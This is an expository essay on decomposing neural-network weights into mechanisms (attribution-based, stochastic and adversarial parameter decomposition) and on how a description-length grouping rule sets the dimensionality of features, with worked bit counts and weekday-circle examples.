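A network's weights stay the same when its inputs change, so they seem a more stable place to look for boundaries than its activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) apply the MDL principle to the network's operations. They look for the division of the weights that gives the shortest description of what the network does on each input, and use that division to define features.

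### Dividing the weights into mechanisms

The weights of a network, written as a single list, are a point in a space with one dimension for every weight. Braun and colleagues look for vectors in this space that add up to the network's weights, and call these vectors parameter components. Each component should be one mechanism, a part of the computation that the network uses on some inputs and that a researcher can remove on others. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers, but a single vector in weight space could hold the whole fact. Removing that vector should change the output for a text about the colour of the sky but not for a recipe.

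Let θ be the network's weights, P₁, P₂ and so on the components, and f(x | θ) the output on input x. The number s₁(x) is 1 if the network uses component 1 on this input and 0 if it doesn't. Braun and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is ‖θ − (P₁ + P₂ + …)‖², which is zero when the components sum to the original weights.
- The minimality loss is D( f(x | θ), f(x | s₁(x)P₁ + s₂(x)P₂ + …) ), where D measures the difference between two outputs. It is small when a few components reproduce the output without the rest.
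- The simplicity loss is s₁(x) rank(P₁) + s₂(x) rank(P₂) + …, where rank(P) is the sum of the ranks of a component's matrices in all layers.

Training cannot minimise a rank directly, because ranks are whole numbers, so Braun and colleagues instead penalise how strongly each component's matrices act along each of their independent directions. They use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, and count the k components with the largest estimates as in use. These estimates are called attributions, so they call the method attribution-based parameter decomposition.

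They derive the minimality and simplicity losses from a count of bits. If there are C components and each rank takes α bits, describing the components in use takes

(log₂ C + α rank(P)) bits for each component in use.

Suppose C is 1,024, so naming a component takes 10 bits, and α is 8. Two rank-one components take 36 bits on an input that uses both. Merging them into one rank-two component reduces this to 26 bits, because the sender names one component instead of two. But on an input that uses only one, the merged component still takes 26 bits, while the single component would take 18. Merging therefore gives a shorter description on average if the network uses both on more than 44% of the inputs on which it uses either.

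A larger α raises this threshold. At α = 0, the shortest description is the whole network as a single component. Braun and colleagues therefore treat α as a setting that controls how finely the method divides the network, so the researcher partly decides where the boundary falls. The choice of α doesn't matter for two components that the network always uses together, because merging them saves 10 bits at any α.

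### From mechanisms to features

Braun and colleagues suggest defining features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". Applied to multidimensional features, their argument runs as follows:

1. On any one input, a network needs only some of the operations stored in its weights.
2. Its mechanisms are the parts that sum to the weights and give the shortest description of the operations it needs on each input.
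3. A feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.
4. If the network always needs several rank-one pieces together, the shortest description treats them as one mechanism.
5. A feature therefore has as many dimensions as its mechanism handles together.

Braun and colleagues argue for the first four steps. They expect their definition to cover multidimensional features but leave these for future work, so the conclusion extends their argument and is not one of their results. The conclusion also assumes that the feature's values lie in the subspace that the mechanism reads. Otherwise, the property that activates the mechanism and the number of dimensions it reads would not belong to the same feature, because the property determines when the network uses the mechanism, not what the mechanism reads.

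If this is right, the network's weights determine whether the weekday circle is one feature or seven. It is one two-dimensional feature if a single rank-two mechanism reads the plane whenever the text names a day. If the network instead has seven rank-one mechanisms, each necessary for only one day, then the circle is made up of seven features that share a plane.

The approach also assumes that mechanisms combine by addition in weight space. Braun and colleagues found that this holds approximately in their toy networks, and theoretical constructions of networks that compute in superposition also satisfy it. They consider whether the assumption holds for other networks an open empirical question.

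### "Cat or car"

The definition also has to count "cat" as a feature but not, in most networks, "cat or car". Braun and colleagues argue that it does so because a network normally has separate machinery for cats and for cars. With the numbers above, a component for cats takes 18 bits on a picture of a cat, while a rank-two component for both cats and cars takes 26. The separate components give the shorter description unless the network has machinery specifically for "cat or car", in which case "cat or car" is a feature too.

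This answer depends on the merged component having a higher rank, and it doesn't always have one. Suppose one piece of a matrix writes a direction u for cats, another writes −u for cars, and later neurons respond to u and −u in unrelated ways. The two pieces write along the same line, so their sum also has rank one. The sum takes 18 bits on either kind of picture, the same as the separate pieces, so the bit count gives no reason to split it.

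*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports signs of this problem in practice. Some rank-one pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the dot product with the input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The researchers responded by adding a further penalty on pieces the network uses often.

### Why a linear map resists endless splitting

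Suppose a layer only multiplies a d-dimensional activation vector by a matrix. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, can keep dividing this operation among more and more latents. Each new latent covers a narrower range of inputs, so fewer latents need to be active at once. Braun and colleagues argue that a decomposition of the weights cannot keep dividing the operation this way, because its components must sum to the matrix. The three losses are lowest for a single d-dimensional component.

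The pentagon shows why. Suppose the matrix is the identity, which returns its input unchanged, and acts on a plane containing five features with directions w₁ to w₅. We could try giving each feature its own piece, which reads and writes that feature's direction. When feature 1 is present alone, the first piece outputs w₁, as it should. But the five pieces sum to 2.5 times the identity. Multiplying each piece by 0.4 corrects the sum, but then the first piece outputs only 0.4w₁, and the other pieces are again needed to produce w₁.

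A spurious solution leaves the five pieces at full size and adds a leftover component of −1.5 times the identity that is never counted as used on any input. All the components then sum to the original matrix, and one piece is enough for each feature. Braun and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which the components are separate expert networks unrelated to the original, and a leftover component supplies the difference between their sum and the original network.

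To exclude such solutions, they require that the output stay the same when any combination of the unused components is removed, completely or in part. If feature 1 is present and a researcher keeps only the first piece and the leftover, the output is w₁ − 1.5w₁ = −0.5w₁, which is wrong. To pass, each piece would have to output nothing for the other four features, so it would have to read a direction perpendicular to all four, and no such direction exists in a plane. Dividing the matrix into five pieces therefore fails, but dividing it into two, one for each dimension, works.

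Braun and colleagues could only approximate this requirement. Checking every combination would take far too many runs of the network, so they used gradient estimates, which can be wrong when an effect is not close to linear.

### Causal importance and random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tests the requirement more directly, with a method that needs less computation. In the earlier method, each component can be as large as the whole network, and the researcher has to choose k, the number of components in use, in advance. The new method divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, and they can be grouped into full components afterwards.

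The method gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on every input. It then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. At g = 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. At g = 0, its strength can be anything from zero to full. At g = 0.95, the method may remove up to 5% of it. Training draws new random numbers at every step and penalises any change in the network's output. A second penalty pushes the importances towards zero, so g should be high only where removing the subcomponent would do damage.

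Trying different combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. If one adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. Splitting an important piece into two halves doesn't lower the penalty, because the network needs both halves and each gets an importance of about 1.

Nobody can measure g exactly, so a tiny network for each subcomponent learns to predict it from the dot product that the subcomponent reads. The researcher no longer has to choose k, but still has to choose the strength of the penalty on importance. In an ideal, noise-free setting, any strength above zero would give the right division.

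### Two results for one plane

Bushnaq and colleagues first applied the method to the toy network of Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in a plane. A matrix W turns five input strengths into two coordinates, and its transpose turns these back into five readings, which pass through a ReLU. The method could use up to 20 subcomponents but found only five of noticeable size. Each contained the direction of one feature, and the network needed it only when that feature was present. On average, the subcomponents were 99% as long as the corresponding columns of W, compared with 89% for the earlier method.

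The separability and mixture indices would classify the pentagon as one irreducible two-dimensional feature. Decomposing the weights recovers the five separate features that the experimenters put in, so in this case it works better than using the statistics of the activations.

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix between W and its transpose. The identity matrix acts on the same plane, with the same five features. They repeated the test in a larger network that stores 40 features in ten dimensions.

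| Matrix | Subcomponents, 5 features in 2 dimensions | Subcomponents, 40 features in 10 dimensions | When the network needs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 40 | Each when its own feature is present |
| Identity | 2 | 10 | Together, on almost every input |

By the argument above, the two pieces of the identity matrix form one two-dimensional mechanism, while the five pieces of W are five one-dimensional mechanisms. The result therefore depends on which operation one examines, even though the plane is the same.

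The difference comes from each matrix's input and from what happens to its output. W acts on the original inputs, which are five separate numbers. If only feature 1 is present, the other four pieces of W receive zero, so removing them has no effect. The identity matrix acts on the plane, where the five directions overlap because only two dimensions are available. The transpose of W also acts on the plane, but each of its five pieces writes to a separate output. A ReLU there can remove the small values caused by other features, and so separate features that a linear operation has to handle together.

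These tests are encouraging but easy, because Bushnaq and colleagues knew in advance how many pieces to expect and could see which ones belonged together without a grouping procedure. Still, success was not guaranteed, since the earlier method failed on the network with the identity matrix.

The arbitrary division between the two identity pieces is a better reason to group them than the bit count. A horizontal piece and a vertical piece sum to the identity, but so do pieces along any other pair of perpendicular axes, so only the pair has a definite role in the network. With an efficient index, naming a component that the network uses on every input takes no bits, so merging the two saves none.

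### One rank-50 mechanism or 100 small ones

The two methods gave different results for another toy network, which has 100 inputs but only 50 neurons and learned to approximate x + ReLU(x) for every input x. An input matrix maps the 100 values to the neurons, and an output matrix maps the neurons' activations back to the residual stream. The network uses several neurons to compute the function for each input, and those neurons are shared with other inputs.

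Braun and colleagues found 100 components, one for each function, each containing part of both matrices. When they removed half of the components but kept those for the inputs present, the output changed only slightly. However, some components also contained part of a second function, so removing them could cause larger errors.

Bushnaq and colleagues again found 100 pieces in the input matrix, one for each function. But the output matrix split into 50 pieces, nearly all of which were important whichever input was present. They interpret these 50 pieces as a single rank-50 mechanism that carries all of the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream.

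They attribute the earlier result to a bad choice of k, the average number of components allowed per input. Braun and colleagues had set k to 1.28, while about one input was present at a time. A rank-50 component used on every input would have taken up most of this allowance, so the method had to divide the output matrix among the functions instead.

Before the experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues thought either answer could be right, so they had no known answer to check the result against. They prefer the rank-50 mechanism because the new pieces match the original network more closely and none contains part of a second function. It also makes sense geometrically, because the activation patterns of 100 functions have to overlap in the space of 50 neurons, and no ReLU follows the output matrix to remove the interference. The identity matrix is a smaller case of the same situation.

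*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that the toy network probably doesn't compute in superposition, and Braun and colleagues had already suspected that its solution depends less on sparse inputs than one would expect. Recovering the network's mechanisms is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on networks that do compute in superposition.

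### False splitting

The number of pieces in the output matrix also depended on the penalty on causal importance. When the penalty was too weak, a single input activated many pieces of the input matrix. When it was too strong, the rank-50 mechanism split into approximately one piece per input, much like the earlier result. This looked like feature splitting, which the method was supposed to avoid, although it was caused by a stronger penalty rather than a larger dictionary. Two warning signs were that the importances fell far below 1 and the network's output was no longer accurate.

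*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* traces most of this splitting to a technical choice, which the researchers called a "math bug" in a post announcing the work. The function that produced the importances could return slightly negative values, because a function that is flat below zero gives training no gradient to revive an unused subcomponent. But a negative importance lets the method subtract a subcomponent, which isn't a form of ablation. The researchers changed the function to return exactly zero instead while still passing back a small gradient, a technique known as a straight-through estimator. They say the false splitting "largely disappears" with this change.

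This is good news for the theory, because the splitting did not come from the definition of a mechanism. But the researchers mention the result only briefly and don't report how much splitting remains. The episode also shows that an implementation detail can easily produce a convincing but false boundary.

### Steps of an algorithm and representations

Braun and colleagues say that parameter components are better understood as steps in the network's algorithm than as representations of properties of the input. In the identity matrix example, the mechanism handles two dimensions, but it activates when at least one of the five features is present, and that property is not a two-dimensional feature. The mechanism carries the plane forward in the same way whichever features are present, so we can't infer the dimensions of the features stored there from the number of dimensions it handles.

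Several mechanisms can also read the same feature. One mechanism might read both coordinates of the weekday plane to predict the next day, while another reads only one coordinate to distinguish weekends from the middle of the week. The definition then gives a two-dimensional feature and a one-dimensional feature in the same plane, with no rule for combining them. The number helix may be a real example, with addition and multiplication as the two mechanisms.

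Braun and colleagues regard shared mechanisms as an advantage because these might explain the geometry of features. For instance, they suggest that an SAE latent for Einstein points in a similar direction to latents for physics because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to anything along that direction. By the same reasoning, neighbouring weekdays would lie close together because the network treats them similarly. But Braun and colleagues did not test this idea, and the circle of months in word-embedding models arises without any such mechanisms.

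### The remaining dependence on data

The inputs still affect the boundary, even though the components must sum to fixed weights. Suppose the network represents coloured shapes at the corners of a square and passes the two coordinates to two ReLU units, one that responds to red and one that responds to circles. One can divide the matrix that maps the coordinates to the units into a component for colour and a component for shape, or into two components along the diagonals, each of which writes to both units. Both divisions sum to the same matrix. The table shows how many components the network needs for each object.

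| Object | Position | Colour and shape pieces needed | Diagonal pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Red square | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

If the four objects are equally common, the network needs 1.00 piece on average with the first division and 0.75 with the second. The penalty on importance therefore favours the diagonals, even though one unit responds only to colour and the other only to shape. SAEs make the same mistake with composed features.

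The preference reverses if colour and shape vary continuously, so that the activation vectors fill the square evenly. The network then needs both diagonal pieces for most inputs, and more than 1.5 pieces on average, while the colour and shape pieces still average 1.00. The method does better here than the SAEs in the earlier toy network, which learned the diagonals even when the strengths varied. The weights limit the possible divisions, but the choice among them still depends partly on the inputs.

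Mechanisms that a network always uses together pose a related problem. In the discussion of the post, a reader worried that the method relies on each mechanism being active on only a few tokens. One of the researchers replied that it can find mechanisms that are active almost everywhere, but conceded that it would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the network used all of them on every token. Two operations that always occur together may have unrelated purposes, which cannot be inferred from how often the network uses them.

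### Rank as a measure of simplicity

The argument treats rank as a measure of how much machinery a mechanism contains, but rank also depends on how the network spreads a computation over its layers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a version of the 100-function network with its 50 neurons divided between two layers. The method gave each function one piece in each layer's input matrix, so a mechanism that reads a single number went from rank one in the original network's input matrix to a total rank of two, even though it handled the same number of dimensions. The output matrices of the two layers together formed one rank-50 mechanism. A three-layer version gave similar results, but in both networks the outcome depended on the random starting point of training.

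To find a feature's dimension, one would therefore have to count the directions that a mechanism reads at one point in the network, not the mechanism's total rank. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have more trouble finding mechanisms that span many layers. They would prefer a measure of simplicity that doesn't change when the same computation moves between layers, and speculatively suggest a quantity from singular learning theory that measures how freely the weights can vary without affecting the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* still describes finding a general measure of simplicity as an open problem.

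Rank can also be lower than the number of inputs that belong together. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, trained a toy network on 30 inputs in six groups of five, where the five inputs in a group were always present or absent together. Their method, which decomposes gradients instead of weights, found one component for each group. They had expected six mechanisms of rank five, but components of rank one worked nearly as well as those of rank five.

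This may be because the inputs in a group were always positive when present. If five inputs each vary independently between 0 and 1, 80% of their average squared length lies along the direction in which all five increase equally. A rank-one piece that reads this direction can capture most of what the group does, although describing the group exactly takes five numbers.

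## A rule for grouping pieces of a language model's weights

In the toy networks, researchers could see which rank-one subcomponents belonged to the same mechanism. A language model has thousands of subcomponents, and nobody knows the right groups in advance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in April 2026, decomposes a small language model and gives an explicit rule for grouping its subcomponents. If a feature has as many dimensions as its mechanism handles together, that number depends on this rule.

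The model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights, trained on part of The Pile, a large collection of text. The researchers decomposed 24 weight matrices, six in each layer, and left out the matrix that converts tokens into vectors and back. They started with 38,912 rank-one subcomponents.

### Choosing the most damaging ablations

Bushnaq and colleagues had tested whether a piece was unnecessary by removing random amounts of it. These random ablations mostly test the average case, and they will almost never reveal damage that requires removing one particular combination out of thousands of pieces. When the researchers decomposed the language model with random ablations alone, a deliberate search found combinations whose removal made predictions worse than random removals did.

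Adversarial parameter decomposition adds this search to the training. The numbers r set how much of each piece to remove, within the limit of its causal importance. Some are still random, but a second optimiser, called the adversary, sets the others to make the output differ as much as possible from the original model's. The adversary takes three steps on each batch of text, and the training then adjusts the pieces and their importances to reduce this difference. The researchers kept the random ablations, with equal weight, because they stop the training from stalling early on.

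An adversary with no restrictions would make the test too strict, because it could exploit noise to make unused pieces look necessary. Suppose 10,000 unused pieces each randomly add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output. Their total is usually about 1, but an adversary that removes all the negative ones can raise it to 50. When the researchers evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same r for a piece throughout a whole batch of texts, so it can't tune its choice to the noise on one input.

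The method also penalises pieces that the network uses often. Up to a constant factor, a piece used n times adds about n log₂(1 + n) to the penalty. One piece with 1,000 uses adds 9,967, while two pieces with 500 uses each add 8,969 in total. Separating two unrelated operations that the network never uses together therefore lowers the penalty by about one unit per use. The researchers justify the logarithm by arguing that errors in a frequently used piece do more total damage, so its weights must be specified with more bits.

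### What the decomposition found

Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were still in use at the end of training, and an average token needed 205 of them. Together, without the leftover component, the subcomponents predicted text almost as well as the original model, with an error of 2.72 against 2.71. Keeping only those with an importance above zero raised the error to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The subcomponents that count as unnecessary therefore still contribute something.

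The researchers repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many initial pieces (roughly 19,000 to 156,000). The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, under a slightly different definition of "in use". In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that adversarial decomposition doesn't keep splitting its pieces when more are available.

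A second comparison is less convincing. The researchers counted how many latents in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, defining a match as a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions. The share was 57% for transcoders and only 2.7% for adversarial decomposition. But the share for decomposition may be low because many pieces had no match at all. When the researchers ran the same decomposition from five random starting points, the best match for a piece in another run had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for its output direction and 0.52 for its input direction. Random directions scored about 0.13.

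The low similarity between runs matters more for feature boundaries. Transcoders trained layer by layer scored 0.81 for separate layers and 0.61 when they covered several layers. Grouping raised the score only slightly, from 0.28 for whole rank-one pieces to 0.32 for the grouped components. The researchers suggest that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions. If so, a boundary found in one run may be only one of several that fit equally well.

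### How far the unused pieces can be removed

The argument against endless splitting assumes that one can remove any combination of the unused pieces. This holds for the decomposition only against a weak adversary. The table shows how far the predictions diverge from the original model's as the adversary takes more steps.

| Steps taken by the adversary | Divergence from the original predictions |
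|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the ablated model is therefore far worse than this uniform model, even though the adversary has changed only parts that were supposed to be at least partly unnecessary.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of pieces explains the output on a sentence about Monday and another explains it on a sentence about Friday. If the unused pieces make no difference, the two sets together should reproduce both outputs. Without that guarantee, a piece from the Friday explanation might interfere with the output on the Monday sentence. The researchers don't know how much robustness this takes, and suggest judging it by the ablations that people are likely to make in practice.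 That standard is reasonable for editing a model but less satisfying for locating boundaries, because two decompositions could both meet it and still divide the weights differently.

### The cost of a grouping

The grouping rule takes the finished subcomponents and looks for the division into groups with the lowest cost:

cost = s₁(log₂ k + αr₁) + s₂(log₂ k + αr₂) + …

Here k is the number of groups, s₁ is the number of tokens on which the network uses group 1, and r₁ is that group's rank. A group may contain pieces from several matrices, and its rank is the total across those matrices. A piece counts as in use when its importance is above 0.01, and a group counts as in use when at least one of its pieces is in use.

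The two terms describe messages to two different receivers. The first receives a description of the whole dataset and already has the list of groups, so naming a group takes only log₂ k bits per use. The second receives a description of a single token and doesn't have the list, so the sender has to transmit the weights, which takes a number of bits proportional to the rank. The number α determines how much the second message counts relative to the first.

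Suppose two rank-one pieces are equally common, with s uses each, and c is the chance that the network uses one of them given that it uses the other. Separately they cost

2s(log₂ k + α).

The network uses both on cs tokens, so it uses at least one of them on 2s − cs tokens. The merged group has rank two and costs

s(2 − c)(log₂ k + 2α),

if one treats log₂(k − 1) as equal to log₂ k. The merged cost is lower when

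α < [c / (1 − c)] × (log₂ k) / 2.

The paper defines a symbol for the number of tokens on which the network uses both groups, but its formula for merging uses that symbol where it should have the number of tokens on which the network uses either group. Taken literally, the formula would give two merged pieces a cost of zero if the network never uses them together, and every merger would lower the cost. The threshold above follows only if the symbol in the formula means "either", which also matches how the text defines the use of a group.

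The table shows an example with k = 1,024, α = 1 and 1,000 uses of each piece. Naming a group then takes 10 bits.

| Chance c | Uses of the merged group | Separate cost | Merged cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,100 | 22,000 | 13,200 |
| 0.2 | 1,800 | 22,000 | 21,600 |
| 0.1 | 1,900 | 22,000 | 22,800 |

The rule merges the pieces in the first two rows and keeps them apart in the third. The two costs are equal at c = 1/6, or about 0.17. Many people would probably expect a higher threshold for "the same mechanism".

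### How the boundary depends on α and k

Solving for c, the rate of joint use, shows that two equally common rank-one pieces merge when c ≥ 2α / (log₂ k + 2α).

| α | Threshold with 1,024 groups | Threshold with 32,768 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

At α = 8 and k = 1,024, this is the same threshold as the 44% in the earlier example based on Braun and colleagues' method. In that example, the percentage is the share of inputs that use both components among all inputs that use either one.

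Even when α stays the same, the number of groups can determine whether merging two pieces shortens the description. At c = 0.15 and α = 1, merging increases the description length from 22,000 to 22,200 bits if there are 1,024 groups, but reduces it from 32,000 to 31,450 bits if there are 32,768. The two pieces and their uses are identical in both cases. Names are longer when there are more groups, so replacing two names with one saves more bits.

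The simple threshold also leaves out the fact that a merger reduces the number of groups by one, which slightly shortens every other group's name. If the other 1,022 groups have 1,000 uses each, this saves about 1,440 bits in total, enough to reverse the result in the last row of the worked example, where merging otherwise adds 800 bits. The threshold for c falls from 0.17 to about 0.05.

Merging two rare pieces can shorten the full description even if the network never uses them together. If each piece is used 500 times, describing the two takes 1,000 more bits after merging, but describing the other groups takes about 1,440 fewer. The total falls only because the two pieces are rarer than average. An efficient index, which gives common groups shorter names, would remove this saving.

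### The merging procedure

The number of possible groupings is far too large to check them all, so the researchers use a step-by-step search:

1. Put every subcomponent in its own group.
2. Calculate how much merging each pair of groups would change the cost, and rank the pairs from best to worst.
3. Choose a pair at random, with a strong preference for the top of the ranking, and merge it.
4. Repeat until only one group is left.
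5. Go back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the cost, and keep the groups from that point.

With the researchers' settings, the search has about an 18% chance of picking the best pair and about a 63% chance of picking one of the best five. The choice is random because a merger that looks best now may block a better grouping later. As a result, two runs on the same subcomponents can end with different groups. When the search merges two groups, it approximates the new group's rank by adding their ranks, though the true rank can be lower.

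Names get shorter as the number of groups falls, so a pair needs a higher rate of joint use to merge late in the search than early on. For example, a pair with c = 0.15 might qualify to merge early but not near the end.

Grouping after training also makes the training stricter than it needs to be. If two pieces form one mechanism, it should be enough that they can be removed together when the network isn't using them. But the groups don't exist yet during training, so the adversary may remove one piece without the other. The researchers suggest that future methods could group the pieces during training.

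### The weekday plane under this rule

Nobody has published the result of applying the rule to a weekday circle, but one can work out what it would do. Suppose a text collection names each of the seven days of the week 1,000 times, and there are 1,024 groups.

In one possible network, a matrix carries the whole plane forward, as the identity matrix did in the toy example. One piece reads the horizontal coordinate and the other reads the vertical one, and both are necessary for every day. Merging them reduces the description length at any α, and at α = 1 it falls from 154,000 to 84,000 bits. The mechanism has rank two, so the day of the week is one two-dimensional feature. If Monday lies exactly on the horizontal axis, the vertical piece is unnecessary on Mondays, but merging still gives a much shorter description.

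In another network, each of seven pieces reads the direction of one day and writes to its own neuron, which has a threshold that only that day exceeds. The network never needs two of these pieces together, so the rule keeps them separate, and the plane holds seven one-dimensional features. This seems closer to the evidence from Llama. Llama responds to the weekdays as seven states, and Feucht and colleagues found that it adds days with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers. A lookup table with a number for each day would suit that mechanism, but neither study identified the weights that read the plane.

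A third network has the seven lookups and one more piece that it needs whenever the text names a day of the week. Merging this shared piece with the Monday lookup reduces their total from 88,000 to 84,000 bits. Adding each further day to the group adds 7,000 bits for the higher rank and removes 11,000, so the rule puts all eight pieces in one group. The lookups have not changed, and the network still never uses two of them together. They share a group only because the network uses each of them together with the shared piece.

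| Pieces | Separate, α = 1 | Merged, α = 1 | Separate, α = 2 | Merged, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates, both needed for every day | 154,000 | 84,000 | 168,000 | 98,000 |
| Seven lookups, one for each day | 77,000 | 119,000 | 84,000 | 168,000 |
| Seven lookups and one shared piece | 154,000 | 126,000 | 168,000 | 182,000 |

In the last row, the weekday is one feature at α = 1 and several at α = 2. The choice would be easier to accept if there were an independent reason to prefer one value of α. The researchers say they did not tune α carefully. They also rarely used grouped components in their analyses, because single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret.

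The second row depends on the approximation for rank. Seven directions in a plane span only two dimensions, so if the seven pieces belong to the same matrix, their sum has a rank of at most two, not seven. With the correct rank, the merged group takes 84,000 bits at α = 1, only 7,000 more than the separate pieces. Shorter names for the other groups would save about 8,700 bits if those groups average 1,000 uses each. The total number of bits would then be lowest with all seven days in one group, even though the network looks up each day separately.

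### Joint use without a shared purpose

The rule is based on how often the network uses two pieces together, whatever the reason. If two pieces are statistically independent and the network uses each on 20% of tokens, then c is 0.2, and the rule merges them when there are 1,024 groups and α = 1. Few pieces are this common, since the network uses an average piece on about 2% of tokens. But in the second layer, two pieces that together direct attention to recent tokens are in use on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. The rule would merge them with each other, which seems right, but also with any other piece that the network uses almost all the time.

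The opposite error occurs when two pieces work together at different tokens. In one layer, one piece responds to the word "it" and another to verbs such as "is". Attention compares the two tokens, and the two pieces together help the model detect phrases like "it is". But the rule counts only joint use at the same token, so it would treat the pieces as unrelated.

This would be a serious limitation for weekday arithmetic. In "Two days from Monday is", the model has to read the day at "Monday" and produce the answer at "is". The rule could not join the pieces that do these two jobs, however closely they depend on each other.

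Modular addition is a harder test, because researchers know from other evidence where the planes are. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) comes closest to recovering known two-dimensional features from trained weights. It studies a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one at a time. It splits the network's output matrix into rank-one pieces with perpendicular directions, ordered by strength. The first twelve pieces form six consecutive pairs, each with its own frequency. For two of these frequencies, a cosine and a sine of the sum fit the values these pieces extract with a relative error below 1%, so each of those two pairs gives a plane containing a circle.

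The pairs are clear only because the researchers could compare frequencies. If the network needs all its circles for nearly every sum, pieces from different circles are used together almost as often as pieces from the same circle. The grouping rule would then combine them all into a single mechanism unless α were very large, so it would probably miss the boundaries between planes in one of the few cases where those boundaries are known.

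### Tests and later methods

Joint use is a good guide to which pieces belong together in the toy networks where it differs between mechanisms. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* kept finished decompositions fixed and compared ten ways to measure which pieces belong together. A score of 1 meant a perfect match with the known mechanisms, and 0 meant a match no better than chance. Joint use measured with the full importance values scored 0.99 across 20 decompositions, while several measures based on how pieces affect the output scored close to zero.

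The result depended on the importance cutoff for counting a piece as in use. Joint use scored 0.98 with a cutoff of 0.1, but 0.76 with 0.01, the published rule's default. Mayner also gave every method the correct number of groups. The published rule has to determine that number itself, based largely on α, so these scores don't show that it would stop merging at the right point. In the networks with several layers, the known mechanisms consisted of pieces in different layers that handle the same single input. Recovering them is useful, but the test did not include a feature with several dimensions.

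Nobody knows the correct groups for the 67-million-weight language model, so Mayner compared how well each method's groups preserved the model's predictions when only some of them were active. Joint use again did better than the alternatives. For example, the model expects "her" after "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to". Activating only the selected joint-use groups restored 99.9% of the difference that all the pieces make to this prediction, while the selected groups from two other methods restored almost none. This supports joint use as a way to form working groups, but it doesn't support any particular boundary between them.

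In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the parts of a model that process a chosen set of inputs, and a leftover component handles everything else. They tried this on the same four-layer model with two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". Decompositions from two random starting points agreed closely, especially in the directions that the pieces read. Decomposing the model on both prompts together gave 77 pieces, 69 of which strongly matched pieces found using one prompt at a time.

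This agreement is better than the full decomposition achieved, but on a much smaller task. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that mechanisms of higher rank, which a multidimensional feature would need, may not be as consistent. Two runs may divide the same plane along different axes, so the comparison would have to be between planes rather than single pieces.

Researchers also swapped the output directions of selected pieces in a 12-layer model, so that it completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Most other predictions hardly changed. The same approach could target sentences about weekdays, but no published decomposition appears to have isolated the weekday plane, or another known multidimensional feature, in a language model.

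It is disputed whether the approach works on larger models. The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described it as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, then applied adversarial decomposition to one matrix in each of three larger models. They showed a language model five inputs, four on which a piece was in use and one from another piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With pieces from adversarial decomposition, the language model succeeded 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen3 8B. With pieces from their own method, it succeeded between 57% and 68% of the time.

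Their comparison used only one matrix per model and their own training runs, and a method that is hard to tune may do badly when other people train it. Still, a rule for grouping pieces is of little use if the pieces are close to meaningless. The method of Cao and colleagues ties each piece of the matrix to one latent of an SAE-like dictionary and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output directly. But it doesn't require the pieces to sum to the original weights, or the unused ones to be removable in any combination, and these requirements were supposed to prevent false splitting. Each piece also has rank one and its own latent, so a multidimensional feature would still need a separate grouping step.

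Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months.

### Which description should be shortest

α = 1 is too small to be the number of bits needed to describe a piece of a weight matrix, so the rule does not measure everything in bits, although it appears to. A rank-one piece that reads the 768-dimensional residual stream and writes to 3,072 neurons consists of 3,840 numbers, which take 30,720 bits at 8 bits each. If α had this value and there were 1,024 groups, two equally common pieces would merge only if c was above 0.9998. With this α, the shortest description for a receiver without the list would therefore keep nearly everything separate. For a receiver who already has the list, the description would be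 shortest with the whole network in one group, as in the earlier method at α = 0.

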